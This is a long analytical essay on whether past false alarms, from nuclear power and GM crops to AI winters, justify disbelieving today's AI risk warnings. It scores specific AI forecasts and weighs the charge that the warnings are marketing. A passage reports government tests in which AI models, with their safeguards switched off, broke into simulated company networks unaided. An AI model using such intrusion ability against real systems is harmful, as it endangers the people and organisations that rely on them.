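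Hansen and Tickner show that the decline in American reactor orders started well before Three Mile Island, though people often blame the accident for the next thirty or so years without new orders. By September 1974 utilities had delayed 57 of the 191 reactors they were building or planning, and fourteen months later they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. Inflation had made it expensive to borrow for construction, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecasters had expected. The accident probably made it harder to recover from a slump that was already five years old. Italy is a better example of an accident changing policy, because the vote there followed so soon after Chernobyl.

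European resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops began without any accident involving them. Monsanto's herbicide-resistant soybeans reached European ports in late 1996. Earlier that year, British ministers had admitted that people were probably dying of a brain disease caught from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Ministers had spent years insisting that beef was safe, and in 1990 one of them had offered his small daughter a burger in front of the cameras. When officials said GM food was safe too, many people did not believe them. Greenpeace and other groups warned of harm to health and wildlife, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products.

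The European Union approved no new GM crops between 1998 and 2004. It then required labelling, and since 2015 it has let member states ban cultivation of approved GM crops. More than half have done so in at least part of their territory. The US National Academies found in 2016 that GM foods on the market were no riskier to eat than conventional ones. A few years earlier, the European Environment Agency had described early signs of harm as "just emerging", in a report passage quoted by The Nature Institute. The agency was more worried that regulators were repeating the weak risk assessments they had once made for asbestos and BSE.

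The public had learned from BSE to distrust reassurance, the reverse of the cry-wolf effect. Participants in Hembach-Stunden and colleagues' weather game also became more cautious after disasters that came without warning, but only for a while. Europe wrote its caution about GM crops into law, and it is still in force almost thirty years later. Similarly, if a government vouches for an AI system that then does serious damage, people could become readier to believe later warnings, including poor ones.

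### The AI winters

AI's own early failed predictions were promises rather than warnings. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM had a computer translate about sixty Russian sentences into English. One of them, Leon Dostert, predicted that machines might translate in important fields within three to five years. US agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation. In 1966 their Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) concluded that it was slower and less accurate than human translation and cost twice as much. American funding for it almost disappeared for a decade or more.

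The mathematician James Lighthill assessed AI for the body that funded university science in Britain. He concluded in 1973 that no part of the field had made the major impact its researchers had promised. Programs that solved toy problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Public funding then ended at all but a few universities.

Another boom followed in the 1980s, when companies bought "expert systems", programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. The rules were expensive to keep up to date, and the programs failed on unusual cases. The market for the specialized computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the Pentagon's research agency soon cut its AI spending.

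The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that humans might be unable to stop a fast machine from pursuing the wrong purpose. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would be the last invention people need make, provided it stayed under their control. These fears about AI had little to do with the booms, and they were not why support was cut after the ALPAC and Lighthill reports. In 1984 Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky gave the best-known warning that came true, telling a conference of AI researchers that the boom's inflated expectations would end in a "winter".

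The winters are therefore poor evidence on whether failed risk warnings cause disbelief. They are better evidence of how far the damage from overconfident forecasts can spread. For years afterwards, many researchers avoided the words "artificial intelligence" and called their work informatics, machine learning or knowledge-based systems, so the damage reached even people who had promised nothing. British funding came back in 1983, ten years after the Lighthill report, largely because Japan had announced an ambitious computing programme, and fear of that competition mattered more than any recovery in the field's reputation.

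During the AI winter of the 1970s, governments stopped funding research, which slowed it and delayed any danger it might have led to. Private companies now fund most AI development and have kept building through periods of public disappointment, so disillusionment today could reduce attention to the risks without slowing the technology much.

### Do technology panics always pass?

*Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (Grady and Castro, 2023), written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gives the most developed version of the claim that technology scares follow a common pattern. Grady and Castro's "tech panic cycle" has four stages. In "trusting beginnings", few people know the technology and fears are low, until alarmists notice it. In "rising panic", journalists and politicians repeat and inflate the alarm. "Deflating fears" begins once the public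 has used the technology and found it useful. In "moving on", the alarmists turn to something newer. Grady and Castro placed generative AI in the second stage in May 2023 and advised governments to hold off on new laws aimed at it.

Grady and Castro illustrate the cycle with printed books, recorded sound and films. Newspapers printed absurd claims about all three. One doctor in the 1920s blamed jazz for tooth decay, and a paper blamed sentimental novels for a girl's suicide. But these examples come from the creative industries, where the fears mostly concerned morals and jobs. Nuclear power and GM crops, which people feared might poison or kill them, do not fit the cycle, because decades of familiarity did not end the opposition and many of the restrictions remain. Like Gartner's analysts with the hype cycle, Grady and Castro decide which technologies to put on the curve and where.

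Even in music, part of the panic passed because the people complaining got something they had asked for. The composer John Philip Sousa warned that recordings would ruin musical skill and objected that manufacturers were copying composers' work without paying for it. The first fear was exaggerated, but Congress acted on the second in 1909 by giving composers a royalty. Grady and Castro themselves report that the American musicians' union, which banned its members from making records in 1942, lifted the ban in return for royalties.

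*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) defines a "technopanic" as an intense public, political and academic response to a new technology. A response can fit this definition without being mistaken, so anyone who calls the reaction to AI a panic still needs a separate argument to show that it is baseless.

In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis lists earlier panics that he says all proved wrong, and calls AI the latest in the series. One of his examples is a pundit who predicted in 2019 that tens of millions would quickly die in the next pandemic. Lewis replies that Covid-19 killed 7 million over three years. That figure covers only the deaths that governments reported, and WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. The pundit may have overstated the toll,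 but warned of a deadly pandemic about a year or less before it arrived, so calling the warning a false alarm seems too strict.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) lists eminent people who were sure that a catastrophe was coming, nearly all of them predicting war. For example, the scholar Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller says that because Morgenthau had been so certain, he lost credibility as the years passed, as Bayes' rule implies he should. Mueller considers AI alarmists cannier because they speak of a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, so if everyone is still alive in ten years, they can claim to have been 90% right.

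Mueller has a point, but survival would not show that the forecast was wrong either. His examples of eminent people forecasting wars badly give some reason for caution about any expert's confidence, but they do not show that the dangers were imaginary. He endorses a New York Times editorial's view that societies can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to, and cites the peaceful end of the Cold War. Governments negotiated arms limits and installed hotlines partly because they feared a nuclear war, so if that restraint helped to prevent one, the fear was useful.

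It also matters who gives the warning. Victorian doctors speculated that the jolting of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers had good reason to fear the overhead wires that electrocuted workmen in the 1880s. Neither group was predicting the end of the world, though commentators sometimes claim that people once did so about trains or electricity. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying anything. With AI, some of the field's leading scientists are giving the warnings, and those who disagree with them have no equally simple calculation that would settle the matter. Experts can still be wrong, as they were in 1976, but the fact that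 amateurs raised false alarms is little evidence that they are.

### The scares people remember

Lists of past panics would be flawed even if every example were accurate, because people decide whether to call a warning a panic after they know how it turned out.

| | The danger was real | The danger was not real |
|---|---|---|
| People acted in time | Little happens, and the warning can look like a panic (damage to the ozone layer) | Little happens, and defenders can credit the precautions (swine flu in 1976) |
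| People did not act | Disaster, which people remember as a scandal and not as a scare (asbestos) | Little happens, and people forget or laugh (coffee and pancreatic cancer) |

A warning can be right or wrong, and people can act on it or ignore it. Little happens in three of these four cases, so all three can supply examples of panics that passed. Asbestos is missing from lists of such panics, although British factory inspectors were warning about it by 1898 and Britain did not ban it completely until 1999. Suppose that 30 out of 100 warnings concern real dangers, and that people avert 20 of these while the other 10 end in disaster. Somebody who collects scares that came to nothing will find 90. All 90 may look baseless, but 20 of them, more than a fifth, were about dangers that would have struck if nobody had acted.

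Hansen and Tickner tried to check such lists by gathering 88 cases that writers had called needless regulation and comparing each with later scientific reviews. About a third of the risks were real. Acid rain, for instance, had damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States, though critics had said it posed little or no threat. In another third, the science was still unsettled. In only four cases had a government acted and strong evidence later shown there had been no danger, which was their test for a needless regulation. These were the 1976 flu campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, limits on irradiating food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn against a blight that did not return.

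However, four out of 88 is not the rate of false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner excluded alarms that never led to regulation. One of these was the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which led many British parents to refuse the vaccine. There is also newer evidence on some of the cases they considered unsettled, such as mobile phones. In 2024 a review commissioned by WHO found no link between phones and brain cancer. Hansen and Tickner were also writing for a European Environment Agency series that favours precaution. The case studies in its first volume were all warnings that proved right and that governments had ignored, so a reader of that volume alone would conclude that warnings are nearly always justified. Grady and Castro are one-sided in the other direction, and would lead a reader to conclude that warnings are never justified.

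Counts of failed warnings have a further bias when the warnings are of human extinction, because a correct one would leave nobody to count it. Anyone looking back will find that all such warnings failed, whether the risks were negligible or large, so this record is weak evidence about the next one. The same bias does not affect warnings of smaller disasters, such as blackouts, epidemics or mass unemployment, because people would survive to record the correct ones. A fair count of those warnings would start from predictions written down before anyone knew the outcome, and would include the ones that came true.

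## The record of AI warnings since 2019 and the charge of marketing

Hedged warnings about AI easily turn into flat predictions as other people repeat them. In its 2019 announcement of the language model GPT-2, OpenAI did not say the model was too dangerous to release, though many people remember that it did.

Prominent AI warnings since 2019 fall into four groups: those that came true, those that did not come true by the date they gave, those whose predicted harm people may have prevented, and those that nobody can judge yet. Some warnings belong to more than one group because one part came true and another did not. The eight below are famous cases, not a random sample, so the share in each group is weak evidence about AI warnings in general.

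### GPT-2

*Better language models and their implications*, published by OpenAI on 14 February 2019, described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI released only a much smaller version, "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It wrote that people might use such models to produce misleading news, impersonate others online, or generate abuse, spam and phishing messages in bulk. It called the decision an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not predict how much misuse there would be, or by when.

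OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August. In August it planned to publish the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the August version changed its mind. It released the full model in November, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People surveyed by Cornell University gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, hardly more than the 6.72 they gave the August version, so there was little to gain by waiting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

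Holding the model back may have prevented some misuse for nine months. But no wave of GPT-2 propaganda came to light even after November, when anyone could download the model, so the warning about GPT-2 itself did not come true. OpenAI had also written that such concerns "may grow over time", and it was right about that. In May 2024 it reported stopping five covert influence operations, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that were using its newer models, though none had gained much of an audience by doing so.

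Some of the criticism in 2019 was about how OpenAI gave the warning. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, pointed to the risks of "hinting about dangers without backing them up". Oren Etzioni, whose institute had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, answered that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them.

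### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that AI models' ability to persuade people and spread disinformation was "a significant area of concern" with an election coming the next year. In January 2024 experts in the World Economic Forum's annual survey ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when nearly three billion people were due to vote. Later that month, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

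The later counts were low. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute in London found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation in the British general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections together. Meta reported in December 2024 that AI content made up less than 1% of the political misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms around that year's main elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University examined 78 uses of AI in elections that the magazine WIRED had collected, and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, used AI presenters to avoid arrest.

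People did act on these warnings. Meta says its image generator refused 590,000 requests for pictures of the leading American politicians in the month before the presidential election. But Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people could have made most of the deceptive items cheaply without AI, through ordinary editing or by hiring an actor. If so, blocking the AI versions prevented little deception, and the warning counts among those that did not come true by their date. This conclusion is less certain than it appears from the counts, which omit any fakes that went undetected. The people who gave the warnings also had not said how many deepfakes, or how many changed votes, would prove them right.

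### Two forecasts by Dario Amodei

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has made a prediction that is easier to check. When asked about jobs at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that AI would be writing 90% of code "in three to six months" and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He thought human programmers would become more productive for a while, because they would still have to specify and design the software, but that AI would eventually take over those tasks too.

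Six months later, ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* concluded that the forecast had not come true, but noted that the share of AI-written code across whole industries would be extremely hard to measure. Amodei disagreed, saying in October 2025 that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer pressed him, he added that this applied to many teams but not uniformly.

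The most careful scoring of the forecast is *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written that same month at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The forecast had failed even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only his own company. AI was writing about half of the code that Anthropic's engineers merged into shared programs, and around 90% only in a minority of teams. A looser count that included single-use scripts might have come close to 90% for the whole company. Because Amodei had not said what he was counting, journalists could report either that he was right or that he was wrong.

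Redwood also estimated how much credibility Amodei should lose for the missed forecast. It read "three to six months" as a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for what happened. Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail and claimed a little over one bit of credit, meaning slightly more than twice the probability Amodei gave to that outcome. A listener who had trusted the two forecasters equally should then favour Redwood's by about two to one, a real but modest loss for Amodei. Redwood was more troubled that he had not plainly admitted the miss, since Anthropic's plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend on people believing what it says about its models. The same author took AI risk seriously, putting the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 20%.

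The forecast then came much closer to being right. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower and better-defined figure. As of May 2026, its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from the low single digits before Claude Code's launch in February 2025. The very large change Amodei predicted did happen, at least at his own company, but more slowly than he forecast. The Star's *Technologists to AI cheerleaders* treated the forecast as hype in November 2025, and the forecast had indeed missed by then, but it would have been unwise to conclude that nothing was happening.

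The 90% figure also matters less than it seems. A year after the forecast, the blogger John Gruber wrote in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that AI might well be writing 90% of new lines of code. But much of that code was for programs that nobody would have written otherwise, so the figure did not show that AI had replaced nine programmers in ten.

Amodei's other forecast was more clearly a warning. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in an essay that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment. Fortune (2026) contrasted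 his conclusion with the repeated warnings of Amodei, his chief executive.

This warning can't be judged yet, because the period it covers runs until May 2030. If Amodei had been certain of the jump and thought it equally likely to come at any time between May 2026 and May 2030, six months without one would lower a 50% chance that he was right only to about 47%. Unemployment that is still low in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against him. Even then, he could argue that he wasn't wrong, because he said only that the jump "could" happen. Low overall unemployment could also hide the fact that new graduates are struggling to find work, though the rise he predicted would be hard to miss.

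Amodei told the same audience in March 2025 that AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, and able to do anything a person can do on a computer, within two to four years, which means March 2027 at the earliest. He was 70% to 80% confident, and said that if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

### Warnings about hacking

The best-supported warning so far concerns software. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic reports that the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks, and that defenders' main difficulty became fixing them fast enough.

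That figure comes from a company with an interest in it, but outsiders have tested the central claim. Jen Easterly, former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, said in Stay Tuned's *America’s Cybersecurity Crisis Starts With Software* that models of this kind are very good at writing code and "therefore very, very good at recognizing flawed code". The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that these two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network, unaided, in every completed run. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

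The tests were easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than intended. The results show that AI can do what Anthropic warned about, but not that criminals have used it to cause a disaster. With both GPT-2 and Mythos, a laboratory held back a model because of possible misuse, and some people suspected a stunt. It would have been a mistake to dismiss the warning about Mythos because the one about GPT-2 had come to little.

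In October 2026 people had to act on such a danger within days. Researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit sites before they were patched. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October nobody had reported mass exploitation.

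This could be a disaster that people averted or a danger they exaggerated, as in the dispute over the millennium bug, but the evidence is better this time. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that attackers broke into decoy servers that one researcher had deliberately left vulnerable. The danger was real, since the same could happen to a site whose owner did nothing. Any estimate of how many ordinary sites would have suffered without the rush is still a guess.

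### The two statements of 2023

The most famous AI warnings are the hardest to judge as right or wrong. The open letter of March 2023 said that AI that competes with human intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". It asked whether people should automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. These questions and the letter's request for a pause are neither true nor false. Civilisation is still under human control, but the letter did not predict that people would lose it by any particular year.

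The one-sentence statement of May 2023, which *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes in full, is a judgement about priorities. Its signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...", but they gave no probability. Someone could agree whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%, which helps to explain why so many people signed it.

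Bensinger and colleagues quote one of the signatories, Geoffrey Hinton, as putting the chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years at 10%, and as saying on another occasion, in April 2024, that he actually thought the risk was above 50%. These figures are more informative than "can pose", but twenty years of survival would be consistent with either. Hinton has also said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate, which is honest but makes it even harder to hold him to one.

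### Who leaves warnings unscorable, and who marks them wrong

| Warning | Deadline | Measurable outcome | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of GPT-2 (February 2019) | None | None | Did not come true for GPT-2, partly true of later models |
| Pause letter (March 2023) | None | None | Not scorable |
| Extinction statement (May 2023) | None | Extinction, with no probability | Not scorable |
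| Election deepfakes (2023 and 2024) | The 2024 elections | None | Did not come true by its date |
| AI writes 90% of code (March 2025) | September 2025 | A percentage, but of what? | Missed its date, much closer at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| Loss of entry-level jobs (May 2025) | May 2030 | Unemployment of 10% to 20% | Not yet scorable |
| Mythos and hacking (April 2026) | None | None | The ability is real, and repairs may have averted harm |
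| PHP flaws (October 2026) | Days | Mass attacks on websites | Perhaps averted |

Only two of the six warnings from before 2026 had both a deadline and a number. Both were Amodei's, neither was about catastrophe, and one was worded too loosely to be judged clearly right or wrong. So the people who give the gravest warnings have mostly not made claims that could be proved wrong. This can be reasonable, since people who are unsure when a danger will arrive should not invent a date, but they could still make smaller predictions about what AI will be able to do next year. Redwood asks for such predictions, and its author worried that marking Amodei down would discourage other executives from making any.

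Critics often count open-ended warnings as failures. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, written for the British campaign Pull the Plug, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) lists warnings that AI would take people's jobs, that "unimaginable risks" were imminent and that humans might lose control. He then declares, "None of that has come to pass." His source for the imminent risks is a news story about the extinction statement, but the statement gave no date. He groups these warnings with Bill Gates's 2004 promise to eliminate spam within two years and Elon Musk's forecast of a man on Mars within ten, both of which missed their deadlines. Jones nevertheless calls the existential threat from AI "very real", mentioning bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure, and directs his criticism at the people who raise the alarm.

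Other critics imply, without saying so, that earlier warnings failed. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, opens an October 2026 commentary with a rogue new model and alarmed experts calling for a moratorium, then reveals that he is describing the spring of 2023. The science writer Philip Ball remarks that the latest warnings are "nothing new". Three critics are too few to show how common this habit is, but they do show that people who give no date for their warnings can still be judged wrong.

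### The charge of marketing

Jones, Serazio and Ball's second reason for disbelief is that they suspect the motives of the people giving the warnings. This reason would hold even if none of the warnings had yet been proved right or wrong. All three wrote after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and after the heads of several AI companies called for slower progress.

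The suspicion that AI warnings are marketing dates back to GPT-2. The day after OpenAI announced the model, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that many academics saw no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. OpenAI had no product to advertise then, but it needed money, and within six months it had set up a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft.

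The simplest version of the charge is that the warnings advertise the product. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that companies that have taken in hundreds of billions of dollars must convince people that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to go public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. He thinks a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising", whether or not the person giving it intends to advertise, and he does not accuse anyone of lying.

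A different complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued this in Scientific American, in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, a response to the 2023 statement. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care. In their view, companies steer regulators towards imaginary dangers with research that outsiders can't check, and then make voluntary promises that commit them to nothing.

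Jones adds that companies may ask for regulation because it raises costs for smaller rivals, a strategy that economists call regulatory capture. In Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), Matthew Petti contends that decisions driven by fear of superintelligence are making AI less transparent and concentrating it in fewer hands. If he is right, acting on the warnings is doing harm, but that is not evidence that the warnings are false or insincere.

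Beyond the question of money, Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, November 2026) that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of the debate. He says journalists assume that the people who build AI must know best, and Silicon Valley has encouraged a myth of geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He wants critics to dispute that framing instead of arguing about whether the risk is 10%. His description of how journalists defer to insiders is persuasive. But he also says that the industry imposed the extinction story, even though his own examples of earlier warnings are the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the physicist Stephen Hawking, neither of whom was selling AI. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had voiced similar fears in the 1960s, so companies didn't invent the story, though they may have profited from it.

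### Scott Alexander's reply

On 15 October, Alexander (2026), a blogger who takes the danger seriously and helped write a well-known forecast of an AI catastrophe, answered the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. Alexander calls every version of the plot theory "clearly false" for three reasons: experts outside the companies are just as worried, company leaders said the same things before they had companies, and the plots would be "incredibly dumb".

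He cites a 2024 survey of outside experts, which covered 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 10% or higher, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. He adds that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who are alarmed, work for no AI company, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning with them and is not worried, runs one worth $3 billion.

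This is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear. It is weaker evidence that outsiders are "just as concerned", because the survey result Alexander quotes does not compare them with company staff, and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey. Hinton did work for Google until 2023, as Alexander mentions, but he left to speak freely and gave up the financial interest that critics suspect.

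The evidence on timing is stronger. Amodei debated the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry, and a 62-page record of that conversation survives. In a 2017 podcast, while working at OpenAI, he said he feared an arms race in which companies neglect safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives that rival laboratories form a coalition to avoid such a race. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

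So these men did not make up the danger to sell a product they already had. But the critics can accept all those dates, because a founder may have believed the warning for years and still choose when to repeat it, how loudly, and which remedies to recommend. People who thought AI would be enormously powerful also had more reason than others to start AI companies, so their beliefs and financial interests aligned from the beginning.

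Alexander has some reason to think the supposed plot foolish. A company that calls its product potentially lethal helps everyone who wants to restrict it, and makers of cars and medicines do not normally advertise this way. Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI offers some support. He found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment, which suggests that companies sell convenience when they pay for airtime. He also calls AI "deeply unpopular", so if the warnings are advertisements, they have not won over the public. But investors may be more impressed by AI's power than frightened by its danger. To prove his version of the charge, Serazio would have to show that people invest or buy more after hearing a warning. His version is also very hard to disprove, because a sales pitch that works "intentional or not" is compatible with any motive.

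The available evidence weighs against the charge that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from immediate harms. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about catastrophe did not consistently make readers less concerned about immediate harms. Company leaders also warn of nearer dangers, and Amodei's most quoted warning of 2025 was about jobs. However, the experiments tested ordinary readers, while Hanna and Bender were worried mainly about regulators, who have less time to spare.

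The charge about favourable rules deserves to be taken more seriously, but the evidence is mixed. In 2025 Congress considered banning state AI laws for ten years, which would have spared AI companies a great deal of regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Amodei had opposed it, though he said he would prefer one federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Someone sincerely worried about AI might take that position, but so might a large company that can afford to comply with rules its rivals can't. OpenAI has sometimes sought lighter rules. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union for lighter treatment of general-purpose models such as its own, even as Altman was publicly calling for regulation. That lobbying seems inconsistent with seeking strict rules to crush competitors, but it is a reason to examine companies' lobbying as well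 as their warnings.

In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, published on an Indian news site, Samrat X and Sharma (2026) describe three camps: people who believe the warnings, people who think the AI bosses are out to fool everyone, and people who can't say. They propose a fourth camp, with perhaps the most sensible conclusion, for people who think both that the bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may kill everyone.

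### Are costly acts better evidence than words?

If warnings are easy to issue, a natural test of sincerity is whether those who issue them give anything up. In theory this works, up to a point. Suppose a company that believes its own warnings has a 40% chance of delaying a risky model, and one that doesn't has a 10% chance. If the odds that a company is sincere start out even, a delay raises them to 4:1. A speech about the danger raises them only to 3:2 if 90% of sincere companies and 60% of insincere ones would give one. But if a delay brings enough good publicity to make up for what the company loses, insincere companies will delay as often as sincere ones, and a delay will not be evidence of sincerity.

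By this standard, OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 was weak evidence, because the laboratory lost little by withholding a research model and became famous for it. The first version of Claude is a better case. When the Council on Foreign Relations interviewer put the marketing charge to him, Amodei answered that Anthropic had held Claude back for roughly six months, in part to avoid starting a race, and had arguably given up the chance to be first, before ChatGPT appeared. The company got little publicity from the delay at the time, but nobody yet knew how popular chatbots would be, so Anthropic knowingly gave up less than it seems in hindsight. Amodei also mentioned a research team that spent about four years studying the inner workings of AI models without any commercial return.

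Restricting Mythos cost Anthropic sales, but the company kept using the model for its own work, and the restriction made news around the world. Its promise in November 2026 to delay training its next model by at least six weeks also combines a cost with publicity. Outsiders can't see how much revenue the company gives up through such delays, so the delays are less convincing than they would be if it published the figures.

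Individuals have made clearer sacrifices. Alexander says that when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Coxon probably gave up millions too. A person who gives up shares has no financial reason to inflate their price, so the charge of marketing does not fit these people, even if Serazio is right that their warnings also help to sell AI.

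No leading company has stopped building AI, which would be the biggest sacrifice it could make. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that people who hear that superintelligence could soon destroy the world will naturally be appalled that those who believe this are still building it at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. Both were answering Scott Alexander, who opposes simply quitting and raising the alarm. He wants to preserve the chance that more careful companies will get ahead and use their lead to make AI safer before reckless ones catch up.

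That argument gives a sincere person a reason to keep building, but an insincere company would make the same argument, so continuing to build is weak evidence of whether a company is sincere. Buterin mainly objects that the plan is dangerous, because each group of builders regards itself as the good one and accelerates.

Private statements can be more revealing than speeches or delays because they have no value as advertising. Hedley's 2017 presentation was for OpenAI's executives, not customers. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises an Axios report of 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models can be released safely. Anonymous conversations with reporters are not fully private, but it would be hard to get so many people to keep up a pretence.

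The early statements, the resignations and the internal doubts make it very likely that most of the prominent warners believe what they say. That is reason to reject the idea of a plot, but it does not make them right. In Morris's model of advice, a minister learns nothing from an adviser who reports danger whatever the evidence, whether out of greed or conviction. Amodei was probably sincere in his prediction about 90% of code, but he was wrong about the date. Tests by people with no commercial stake in AI should therefore count for more than sincerity, because results such as the UK institute's break-ins are just as worrying whether or not OpenAI's executives believe their own warnings.

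## Surveys of public concern and trust, 2021 to 2026

People can tire of a warning even if they think the person giving it is sincere. Surveys that repeated the same question in the same words should show whether the public has tired of AI warnings since 2023, but few pollsters have done this. Our World in Data notes in *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* that long-run, comparable opinion data on AI is rare.

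### The Pew series

The best series comes from the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation that recruits its panel of respondents at random. Six times since 2021, it has asked US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center (2026) published these results:

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned | Stage of the cycle |
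|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | Before ChatGPT |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | Two weeks after ChatGPT's release |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | Boom, two months after the extinction statement |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | Enthusiasm cooling |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | Two months before GPT-5 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | New boom |

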